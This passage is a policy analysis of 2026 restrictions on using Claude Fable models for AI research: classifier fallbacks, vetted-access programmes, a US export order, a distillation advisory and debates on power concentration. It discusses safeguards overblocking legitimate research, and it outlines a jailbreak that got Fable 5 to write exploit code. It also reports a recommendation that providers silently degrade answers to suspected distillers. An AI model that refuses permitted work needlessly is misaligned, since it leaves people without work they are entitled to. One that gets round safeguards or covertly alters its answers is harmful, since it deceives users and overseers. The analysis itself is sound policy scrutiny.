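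Academics who study how models reason can also trigger the distillation safeguard. Anthropic blocks requests for the model's internal reasoning and recommends no fallback model. According to its API documentation, common triggers include a prompt that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" section before it answers, which is also an ordinary way to set up an experiment. Researchers can still request a summary of the reasoning through a separate setting, but a summary is a poor substitute if they want to study the exact wording.

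Evidence about safety researchers is weaker. They can see from the notices whether a particular request triggers the safeguard, but they can't find out in advance whether a six-month project will trigger it. One commenter reported being switched to Opus while checking a paper's mathematics, which looks like a false positive. Mowshowitz had hardly run into the classifiers when he reviewed Fable 5, but he writes about AI and doesn't train it. These accounts show that mistakes happen, but not how often. Constantin (2026) observed in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that the loudest complaints came from Western researchers, although Anthropic had built the restrictions to keep out Chinese laboratories.

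### Which later models have the restriction

The restriction still applies to Anthropic's best public models, and in September Anthropic extended it to a cheaper one.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Does it restrict frontier LLM development? | Model that answers flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | Yes | Opus 4.8 at first, now Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | No | None needed |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | Yes | Opus 5 |
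| Opus 5.5 | September | Yes, for a small set of tasks | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | Yes | Opus 5 |

The entries for the Opus models come from Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which gives kernels for certain AI chips as an example of what Opus 5.5 restricts. Anthropic says it matches safeguards to each model's abilities. That fits the pattern, since Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. The limit therefore shifts as Anthropic's models improve and it can offer a stronger fallback, as it did when it replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5.

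Customers now see a notice when the restriction on AI development affects them, but they could otherwise easily miss it, because Anthropic gives it much less prominence than the restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. The system card for Fable 5.1 opens by naming biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields, without mentioning AI development. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes Fable's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. The help page is the clearest source, because it names all three Fable models and lists frontier LLM development among the subjects that trigger a fallback.

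Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, promotes the model for machine learning research. Suggested uses include repeatedly changing a system, measuring the result and improving it, and running ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed. The restriction is narrow enough to allow this, so a rival can use Fable 5.2 for many of its experiments, as long as it gets the large-scale engineering done some other way. Anthropic has also disclosed that it reduced some of Fable 5.2's AI research abilities during training. This reduction doesn't trigger a classifier, so customers get no notice when it affects their work.

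It is less clear whether vetted users of Mythos face the restriction. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 relaxes "certain" safeguards. The fields it names are life sciences and, in the near future, cybersecurity, which suggests that the limit on AI development remains. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the safeguards on Mythos 5.2 are looser "primarily" in those two fields, so they may be looser in others too.

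Anthropic has also given inconsistent reasons for the restriction. In the system card for Fable 5, it justified the safeguard by the danger of speeding up developers with weaker protections. In the API documentation, it defines the category as help with "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict, and a heading elsewhere in the system card calls the original version "competitive use safeguards". Both reasons can be true, but customers can't tell whether Anthropic means to restrict dangerous development or competition. The difference matters to a university laboratory that trains a large model and sells nothing, since it might pose the danger without competing. It also matters to a careful rival that poses little danger.

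The safety argument may have become stronger since June. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 is still below its threshold for automated research. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Research can speed up without progress speeding up as much, so the estimate doesn't settle the dispute. But it does suggest that Anthropic is now close enough to the threshold that it should explain publicly how it would treat customers' research if a model crossed it.

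### What other developers do

Neither OpenAI nor Google describes a filter for customers' AI research in its contract terms or safety framework. Both have concentrated on distillation. Either company could filter research requests without saying so, so the lack of a published rule doesn't imply permission. If Google ever finds that one of its models substantially speeds up AI progress, it will have to decide whether its safety case for release must address a rival's use of Gemini as a risk.

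A filter would be of little use to Chinese developers of open-weight models, whatever policy they adopted, because a rival with its own chips can run a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro without sending the developer any requests.

These alternatives limit the effect of Anthropic's restriction. On FrontierSWE, a test of programming by AI agents, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%. Opus 5.5 scored 62.3%, and customers whose requests are flagged get the older Opus 5, so they would probably do better with GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI allowed the work.

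Even Kimi may be a better choice than the fallback, Opus 5. Kimi now scores higher by Raschka's measure, since no public closed model had matched its current score before Fable 5.1 came out in September. That measure is a general index, on which open-weight models may look better than they are, and Kimi could be worse at writing kernels for unusual chips. Still, a rival with enough chips to train a frontier model can run Kimi. The restriction therefore deprives such a rival only of Fable 5.2's advantage over the best substitute, which seems modest in December 2026. An academic with a small budget may find it harder to switch, especially partway through an experiment that must use one model throughout.

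### Vetted access for biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic's restrictions on biology and cybersecurity also affect people doing legitimate work. It has responded partly by improving its classifiers. In August it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards, and it says the update substantially reduced false positives. But a more accurate classifier can't solve the whole problem. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because virology, toxicology and molecular design can all serve harmful purposes too.

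So Anthropic also checks who is asking. In June it limited Mythos 5 to a few partners and promised to widen access later. It now runs two programmes that organisations can apply to.

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval provides |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | Security teams with a legitimate defensive purpose | Advanced cyber abilities on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
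| Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations doing legitimate life-sciences research | Claude's most capable models, for internal research and development |

The cyber programme seems to have grown quickly. Anthropic's help page for the Opus models still excludes Opus 5.5 from the programme, while the product page for Fable 5.2 includes Opus 5.5. Both pages describe the purpose an applicant should have, but not the evidence Anthropic asks for or how long a decision takes, so a small laboratory can't judge from them whether it is worth applying.

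Anthropic also uses what it calls "account trust signals" to reduce mistaken blocks on Opus models. These could help a long-standing customer who has never applied for anything. But Anthropic doesn't explain what the signals are where it mentions them. A customer therefore has no way to know whether its account counts as trusted, or to correct a mistake, whereas an applicant to a formal programme at least gets a decision.

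Developers can also provide a dangerous ability safely by putting it inside a product that can do only one job. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for weaknesses and suggest repairs for a person to review. Every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it, without access to Mythos itself. A similar product for AI research might test a customer's model for deception or look for errors in a safety experiment. It would give safety researchers some of the benefit of Anthropic's best model while offering little to someone who wants help with a pretraining pipeline. It would suit standard tests better than new research, because its designers can't anticipate every experiment.

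### What a programme for AI research would need

AI researchers have no equivalent programme. The help page for Fable directs cybersecurity customers to an application and promises more access for biology, but customers whose AI development work triggers the safeguard can only change the request, use another model or send feedback.

Anthropic could not simply copy the other two programmes. Checking an applicant's identity removes much of the risk in biology, because an established drug company is very unlikely to be building a weapon. The best-established applicants in AI include OpenAI and Google, which are also the most able to use Fable to build a frontier model. Limiting approved customers to internal research stops a drug company from passing its access on to strangers, but it wouldn't help in AI, where the restriction is aimed at rivals' internal research.

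An AI research programme would therefore have to assess the project more than the institution, starting with the project's scale. Suppose a university wants to train small models with deliberate flaws on 64 H100 chips for 30 days. At the rate used earlier for a well-run training job, this comes to about 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The earlier frontier training run, with 10,000 chips for 90 days, was about 470 times larger. A ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations per year would admit the university and exclude the frontier run. The provider can't see the customer's chips, but the university could ask its cloud company to confirm the bill. Because the university would consent, this would avoid much of the difficulty that arises when companies exchange customers' records without their knowledge.

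Much AI research consists of small experiments, so a rival could stay below the ceiling and use the results in a larger run elsewhere. Applicants should therefore also have to declare their funders and anyone else who will use the work. Publication is harder to handle, because an academic who writes a much faster kernel with Fable's help will want to release it, and then every frontier developer can use it. The programme could let participants publish their findings freely and require a separate review only for training software that would also be useful at a very large scale.

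Participants would need better notice than customers get now. From the category "frontier_llm", customers can see which policy applied, but not whether their question, an attached file or a search result triggered it. More detail would also help attackers avoid the classifier, which is a good reason not to give it to everyone. That risk is smaller with verified customers, who have put their names to a project and have something to lose. Participants could also submit a description of planned work and learn in advance whether the safeguard would apply.

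Customer feedback may improve a classifier over several months, but that won't help a researcher with a conference deadline next week. Appeals should therefore go to a person who can lift the restriction for that project. That person should decide within a stated number of days and give a reason for any refusal. The provider should also publish what share of appeals succeed, because if most do, its definition is too broad.

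A reviewer has to know what a project is to judge it, and an applicant that develops AI will be reluctant to describe its unpublished methods to Anthropic. An outside reviewer could hold the full application and give Anthropic only the account, the permitted tasks, the computing limit and the expiry date. Anthropic's classifiers would still process the applicant's requests, but automated monitoring can report a type of problem without showing the text to staff. The applicant would have to trust the reviewer, which could promise by contract not to work for the applicant's competitors for a few years.

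The reviewer also needs the technical knowledge to tell a safety experiment from early work on a frontier model. METR has that knowledge and has already disagreed publicly with part of Anthropic's reasoning. Universities could vouch for their own staff, as Longpre and colleagues suggested for people who test models for flaws, though a university has an interest in getting its researchers approved. Fees from the provider would weaken any reviewer's independence, so several providers could pay into a common fund and accept the same decisions, if competition law allowed it.

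Rival frontier developers would be the hardest applicants. The programme could admit a rival that showed the reviewer it had strong safeguards, perhaps starting with its safety team and under the same monitoring as everyone else. Anthropic could still refuse such a rival under its contract, but it could no longer give safety as the reason.

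## Government involvement since June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the day after Anthropic published its revised account of Fable 5's limits on AI research, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreigners. The government was worried about hacking, but people who used the models for AI research lost access along with everyone else.

### The order of June 12

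The order required a licence to export the two models, re-export them or transfer them within the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covered every location abroad and everyone in the country who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all customers that night. Its other models stayed available.

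Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. If so, the order did little for security, since foreigners could get the same help from Kimi, a Chinese model.

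The government restored access in stages. On June 26 it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, according to wording quoted by Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

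Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging more often, which could include an engineer's work to fix a crashing training job. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, computing power for government tests, and its misuse reports before publication.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

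American export law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. Just Security notes that Commerce has done this fairly regularly with chips bound for China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by people from specific countries, including China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for excluding every foreigner. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

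Neither provision establishes that a customer receives an export by sending Claude a question and reading the answer. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable customer never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

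Commerce's best answer may be that access to a model amounts to release if a customer can copy the model's abilities by asking enough questions, which is known as distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts this, because the rules don't treat handing over a compiled program as a release of its source code, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct one from the other. The distillation argument might justify requiring a licence for an account that sends millions of requests, but it is much weaker for a Canadian who asks Fable to fix a slow data loader, because one answer doesn't give them a copy of the model.

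Rozenshtein raises another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because the rules cover information necessary to develop controlled items. Under this theory, detailed help with designing an advanced AI chip might require a licence, because the United States already controls those chips. Help with a pretraining pipeline probably would not, because the government withdrew its only control on model weights in May 2025.

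Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the government lifted the order a week later. The courts may therefore never settle the question, though Congress could. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use.

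### The September advisory on distillation

The June order restricted customers' AI research only as a side effect, but the government addressed model-building directly when it turned to distillation. The White House had accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), three American security agencies, issued the fullest official account in a joint advisory on September 8.

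The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. They listed the models each company had used and the abilities it sought. For example, they wrote that Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They wrote that MiniMax had also used Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its own software. This use is research assistance, but the agencies made no separate recommendation about it.

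The lists are more specific than earlier American accusations, but the agencies published no records that would let an outsider check them. At least one entry can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in early 2025, GPT-5 that August and Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used them for something later. Some details also repeat what Anthropic had published in February, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so the advisory is only partly independent confirmation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies inferred the Chinese government's awareness and presented no direct evidence of it. Together with the companies' own reports, the advisory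 makes it very likely that large campaigns happened, but it is much weaker evidence that Chinese developers depend on them.

The agencies recommended that American AI companies detect suspicious accounts, share their findings with one another and with cloud companies, and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. A provider might shorten the model's reasoning, vary its style or give a different but correct line of reasoning, all without telling the customer. The government was recommending silent degradation three months after Anthropic had apologised for it.

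The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was in June. A distiller who learns that a provider has downgraded an account can move to another account. Some of the changes would also do little harm to a customer who was flagged by mistake, since a correct answer in an unusual style is still correct, but shallower reasoning could ruin an honest customer's work. The agencies wanted providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but a provider can only do that if it knows who they are, and a benchmark run by an unknown academic can look much like distillation. SecureWorld adds that, now that the practice is public, any heavy user may wonder whether it applies to them.

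China's government replied the next day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The state-run Global Times reported that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the United States, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to act against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Coverage at the time included little or no comment from the six companies.

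The charge of a double standard has some merit. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits from authors and artists for training on their work without permission. But the ministry was defending distillation, which the agencies had already accepted as legitimate, and it did not answer the more serious accusation about the false accounts and the resellers.

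The advisory imposed no penalties, and people still disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

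### "Pacing the Frontier" and the Institute for Progress

A second debate concerns what developers do with their own models. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) counted over 1,300 signatures and published a report that tested the letter's reasoning.

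IFP identified three claims in the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to slow down is a good response. It found empirical support for the first. In one open-ended safety project, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. METR used a simple model to forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August, Epoch AI's benchmarks did not show AI progress itself speeding up. IFP thought the other two claims relied more on qualitative argument than on measurement, though it could not rule them out.

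The term "pacing" is vague, so IFP proposed a definition. Under it, the government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety work, or to serving customers and building applications.

This would restrain the developer's own research and might leave more computing power for its customers. IFP doesn't explain what should happen if those customers use it for the same kind of research. If Anthropic cut back its automated research at a threshold and sold the spare capacity to a rival just below it, the rival could carry on the work Anthropic had stopped. A threshold would therefore have to cover outside developers who rent a model as well as the company that trained it.

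IFP deals with customers mainly in recommendation 17, on distillation. It would start with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, partly because a model gains less from distillation the smaller it is relative to the model it copies. IFP also wants the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to explain when companies can share information about distillers without breaking competition law, and wants Congress to protect such sharing by statute. It would strengthen an existing bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, so that courts promptly dismiss cases over protected sharing, because companies might not share anything if they could raise the protection only after months of expensive litigation. IFP would also have CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, work with companies on guidelines for minimum safeguards.

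IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months and says that countering distillation could add about seven more. That would be a very large gain from some legal guidance and better detection. The estimate comes from the American industry, which stands to benefit from the policy, so it deserves some scepticism. It also assumes that countermeasures work, but Alibaba recovered quickly from Anthropic's bans, which suggests they may work only partly.

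### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the government should be able to block the deployment of a dangerous model, based on an outside assessment. In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside frontier companies, and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

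These rules would mainly bind developers' own research, but the waiting period could also shrink developers' lead over their customers. In the earlier example, outsiders are four months behind and the speed-up from AI doubles every four months, so the developer does research twice as fast as they do. If the developer had to wait three months before using a new model for research but released it on the same date as before, its head start would fall to one month, and it would do research only about 1.2 times (2<sup>1/4</sup>) as fast as outsiders.

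Customers would benefit only if the provider let them use the model for that research, and a waiting period might make the provider less willing to. Anthropic would be unlikely to want a competitor's engineers to build their next model with Claude while its own staff could not. A sensible version of the rule would therefore start the wait when the model is ready and apply it to every frontier developer that uses the model, whoever trained it.

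### Bills and existing laws

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Because the bill targets AI systems rather than their sellers, it would seem to cover both Anthropic and a customer who built a forbidden model with Claude's help. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The reach of that ban would depend heavily on how it defined recursive self-improvement. If the definition included any AI that helps build better AI, the ban could cover Jonathon Ready's search ranker.

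The laws in force apply to whoever develops a model. The European Union's AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand documents about general-purpose models and run its own evaluations, with help from independent experts. The Act's strictest duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. The frontier training run in the earlier example used about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a customer that trained such a model would face the AI Act's strictest duties if it sold the model in Europe, but not SB 53's duties. A university that trained small models on 64 chips would be far below both thresholds. Neither law specifically requires a provider to find out whether its customers are building AI.

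| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Developer's own research | Customers' AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Open letter | Main subject | Unspecified |
| IFP's report | Recommendations | Limits above a threshold | Measures against distillation |
| Amodei's November plan | Proposal | Yes, including a wait | Only indirectly, unless the customer is a frontier developer too |
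| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Yes | Apparently yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House | Not the main target | Foreign customers, if the model is controlled |
| EU AI Act and California's SB 53 | In force | Reporting and safety duties | Only when the customer trains a large enough model itself |

### Public rules and company rules

A weakness of company rules is that Anthropic decides whether its competitors may use its best product. A government official with nothing to sell could make that decision more fairly, and a customer could challenge it. Legion Legaltech, for example, sued the government within two weeks of the June order. By contrast, a laboratory whose requests are blocked by Anthropic's classifier can send feedback.

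The order made a poor case for public control, however. The government's letter gave no details, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox. The best reply is that this criticism applies to one order, not to public rules in general. Anthropic made that argument while complying, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* draws a similar contrast with Europe, where the AI Office's powers have a published legal basis.

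The government's June order restricted foreign researchers more than Anthropic's own rule did. Anthropic refuses companies that are majority-owned from places such as China, but a Chinese or French engineer at an American university can use Claude like anyone else. The order excluded both because of their nationality. Rozenshtein points out that it also risked locking out some of the Anthropic researchers who were needed to fix the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that employers would have to work out which of their staff could reach the models, even indirectly through an internal tool. The rule would also have been easy to get around, because, as the R Street Institute notes, nothing stopped an American from asking a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

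A government can reply that it sometimes has to act before a better rule is ready, and that it may know of threats it cannot disclose. It can also correct the problem, as it did on June 26 when it approved organisations along with their foreign staff. That approach is much better for AI research than restricting access by nationality, because a university can vouch for what a researcher is building, which nationality does not indicate. The damage abroad may be harder to repair. RUSI expects such cut-offs to push other countries towards using open-weight models and building their own, which would leave American providers and officials with less influence over how those countries do AI research.

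Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out small ones. The worry is reasonable. Anthropic could easily afford an outside assessment that costs a few million dollars, but the same bill could put a start-up out of business. Legal protection for sharing information could also protect companies that circulate a blacklist of rivals. But company rules protect incumbents too, since Anthropic's contract lets it refuse any competitor. Public rules can at least exempt small developers by setting a high computing threshold, and can limit information-sharing to evidence of fraud. Amodei's waiting period would also burden the leading companies the most, because they have much stronger models to hold back.

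RUSI is more worried about the government gaining undue influence over AI companies than the reverse. Without a common standard, each company negotiates with the federal government alone, and a company that the Pentagon has just declared a supply-chain risk, as it had Anthropic, is poorly placed to refuse a request. The government could then shape what a provider sells without passing a rule.

Secrecy makes all of these problems worse. Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary preview of new models for the government, but the threshold for which models qualify is classified. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. *AISN #75* also observes that a government willing to block models over hacking could prohibit companies from fully automating AI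 development. If the government did this by private letter, a researcher who lost access might never learn whether the provider or the government had made the decision, or what would change it.

Details of a jailbreak help attackers, which is the usual defence of secrecy. This justifies withholding the prompt that gets past a safeguard until the developer has fixed the safeguard, but not hiding who has lost access, under which law, for how long and how they can appeal. A government could publish those four facts on the day of an order and show the technical evidence to a judge or a cleared independent reviewer.

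## Whether wider access spreads or concentrates power

When a company or government sets rules on who may use the best models for AI research, it affects which developers can keep up with the leader. Critics of Anthropic's restriction on Claude Fable 5 say it concentrates power in a company that is already ahead. Defenders reply that wider access would speed up a race and help less careful developers. The two sides often have different customers in mind. Critics tend to talk about universities and safety researchers, while Anthropic worries most about rivals with large data centres.

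### The case for wider access

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls the restriction a "pulling up of the ladder", because other laboratories, academics and open-source developers would have to catch up without Anthropic's best model. It also objects that a small group at one company moved AI research overnight from an ordinary use of Claude to the same category as bioterrorism and cyberattacks.

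In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) argues that Anthropic's real mistake was to assume that "the decision was theirs to make". He compares AI with the early internet, which telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to close off. Engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept its foundations open, and people built whole industries on them without asking anyone's permission. This is a good argument for letting people build with AI, but a weaker reason to expect them to catch up with frontier developers. Almost anybody could afford to put up a website in the 1990s, whereas Konwinski himself puts the cost of training a new frontier model in the billions.

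Andrew Ng, formerly of the research team Google Brain, complains in *Open platforms beat power plays* (2026) that Anthropic is being unfair, since it benefited from research that others published freely, including Google's paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to use its tools to write competing software. The comparison works well against a clause that protects Anthropic's sales, but it is weaker against the safety argument, because Microsoft's tools were never likely to do most of a software company's research.

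The worry about withheld access predates both Fable 5 and the criticism of Anthropic in June. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers. Seventeen expected companies or governments to reserve more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Concentrated power was among the concerns the interviewees raised most often. The sample is too small to show how likely this is.

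Access could also matter to people who never train a model, such as watchdogs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that existing checks on power work "only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They suggest giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI systems good enough to detect, document and contest unlawful or harmful uses of AI.

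### Equal access for outside scrutineers

The most detailed case for equal access, *Model access for third parties*, covers only some outsiders. It argues that safety researchers, auditors, forecasters and similar groups should have models about as good as those that developers' own staff use. It leaves out rival developers, partly because giving them access raises harder problems and partly because they have their own models. It also leaves out the public, though it acknowledges that public access would help counter concentrated power.

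The essay suggests that insiders' advantage could grow from twofold to sixtyfold, and that equal access might help outside organisations more than making them ten times as large. That comparison depends on the date. On the essay's forecast, equal access would at most double an auditor's output in June 2028, much less than the gain from ten times the staff. By February 2029, equal access would help about as much as the extra staff, or more. The essay recommends settling access early because the first arrangements will probably last.

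It said safeguards were probably not a large part of the problem, because it had found no outside safety researchers who said that refusals blocked their work. Several commenters disagreed. One wrote that Fable blocked anything involving pretraining, even for toy models, though another had used it on small models for about two million tokens without a block. An employee of METR wrote that always working under Fable's safeguards "would be pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". According to another comment, Apollo Research had no version of Fable without the AI research classifiers, whereas OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such guardrails for pre-release tests.

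These scattered reports from the summer of 2026 don't show how often the safeguards get in the way. In the argument that followed, some commenters thought evaluators should keep quiet about any special access, because disclosing it would lead other organisations to pester the companies for the same. Others thought it clearly bad for an evaluator to stay silent about a restriction that affects its work. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to complain about that company, so evaluators are a weak check on a developer that can withdraw their access at will.

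Another commenter pointed out that when safety work matters most, most safety researchers, including most of those at frontier companies, will be working outside the leading company. If so, denying access to all rival developers would exclude some of the people equal access is meant to help. A provider could give access to a rival's safety team but not to the engineers who train the rival's models, though it would have to trust the rival to keep the two groups separate.

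### The case against wider access

Anthropic says it worries about developers with weaker safeguards, but its promise to delay a dangerous model also depends on having a lead. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, a newsletter article from June 2026, reports a suspicion that Anthropic wants a large lead so that it could later pause and spend computing power on making AI safe. A company that simply wanted to dominate would also want a large lead, and outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's conduct which motive it has. The article concludes that the public should worry less about Anthropic's motives and more about who makes the decision. It adds that forcing a company to sell to its competitors has drawbacks too.

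Some people fear government power more than the power of a leading AI company. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier hope that AI companies, and Anthropic in particular, would keep some bargaining power with the government even if it nationalised them. On that view, weakening the leading company could remove a check on officials. But several strong companies could also provide that check, and probably a better one, because a government can pressure one company more easily than five.

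A less obvious objection is that wider access may mostly help organisations that are already large. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) identifies the money needed for computing power as the most immediate source of concentration. Computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and customers' money pays for more computing power. Groups without that computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their frontier models. A university with access to Claude but no chips remains outside this cycle, while a rival with a data centre can use the same access to run thousands of experiments.

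### Four rules compared

Suppose a developer's research output is its computing power multiplied by the speed-up it gets from AI. The leader has 5 units of computing power, a rival has 4 and a small laboratory has 0.1. The leader's internal model makes research 4 times as fast, its public model twice as fast and the fallback model 1.5 times as fast. Without AI, the speed-up is 1.

These numbers are invented, although *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that 4 is also the average productivity gain Anthropic's staff reported from Claude Mythos Preview. Multiplying by computing power is reasonable because a developer with twice as many chips can run about twice as many automated researchers.

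| Rule | Leader | Rival | Small laboratory | Total | Largest developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader uses its best model; others get the fallback | 5 × 4 = 20 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 | 26.15 | 76% |
| All outsiders get the public model | 5 × 4 = 20 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 28.2 | 71% |
| The leader abstains; others get its best model | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 21.4 | 75% (the rival) |
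| Nobody uses AI for frontier work | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 9.1 | 55% |

When the leader replaces the fallback with the public model, the rival gains 2 units of output and the small laboratory gains 0.05. The leader's productivity advantage over the rival shrinks from 3.3 times to 2.5 times, which could decide who builds the next frontier model. Its advantage over the small laboratory shrinks from 133 times to 100 times, which still leaves the laboratory too far behind to affect that outcome. Access therefore affects competition between large developers far more than it helps small ones.

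The rival also stays 40 times as productive as the small laboratory under all four rules, because each rule speeds up both by the same factor. The laboratory could narrow the gap only with more chips, or with better terms than the rival gets.

The calculation leaves out several things, but most of them wouldn't bring the small laboratory close to the leader. A team with few engineers might gain more from the public model than a large company does. If its speed-up were 4 instead of 2, its output would be 0.4, still only 2% of the leader's. If experiments need ever more computing power, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies, chips matter even more than they do in this calculation. If the leader's speed-up is nearer to the 1.9 that METR estimated for research inside Anthropic, its output falls to 9.5 and the choice between these rules matters less.

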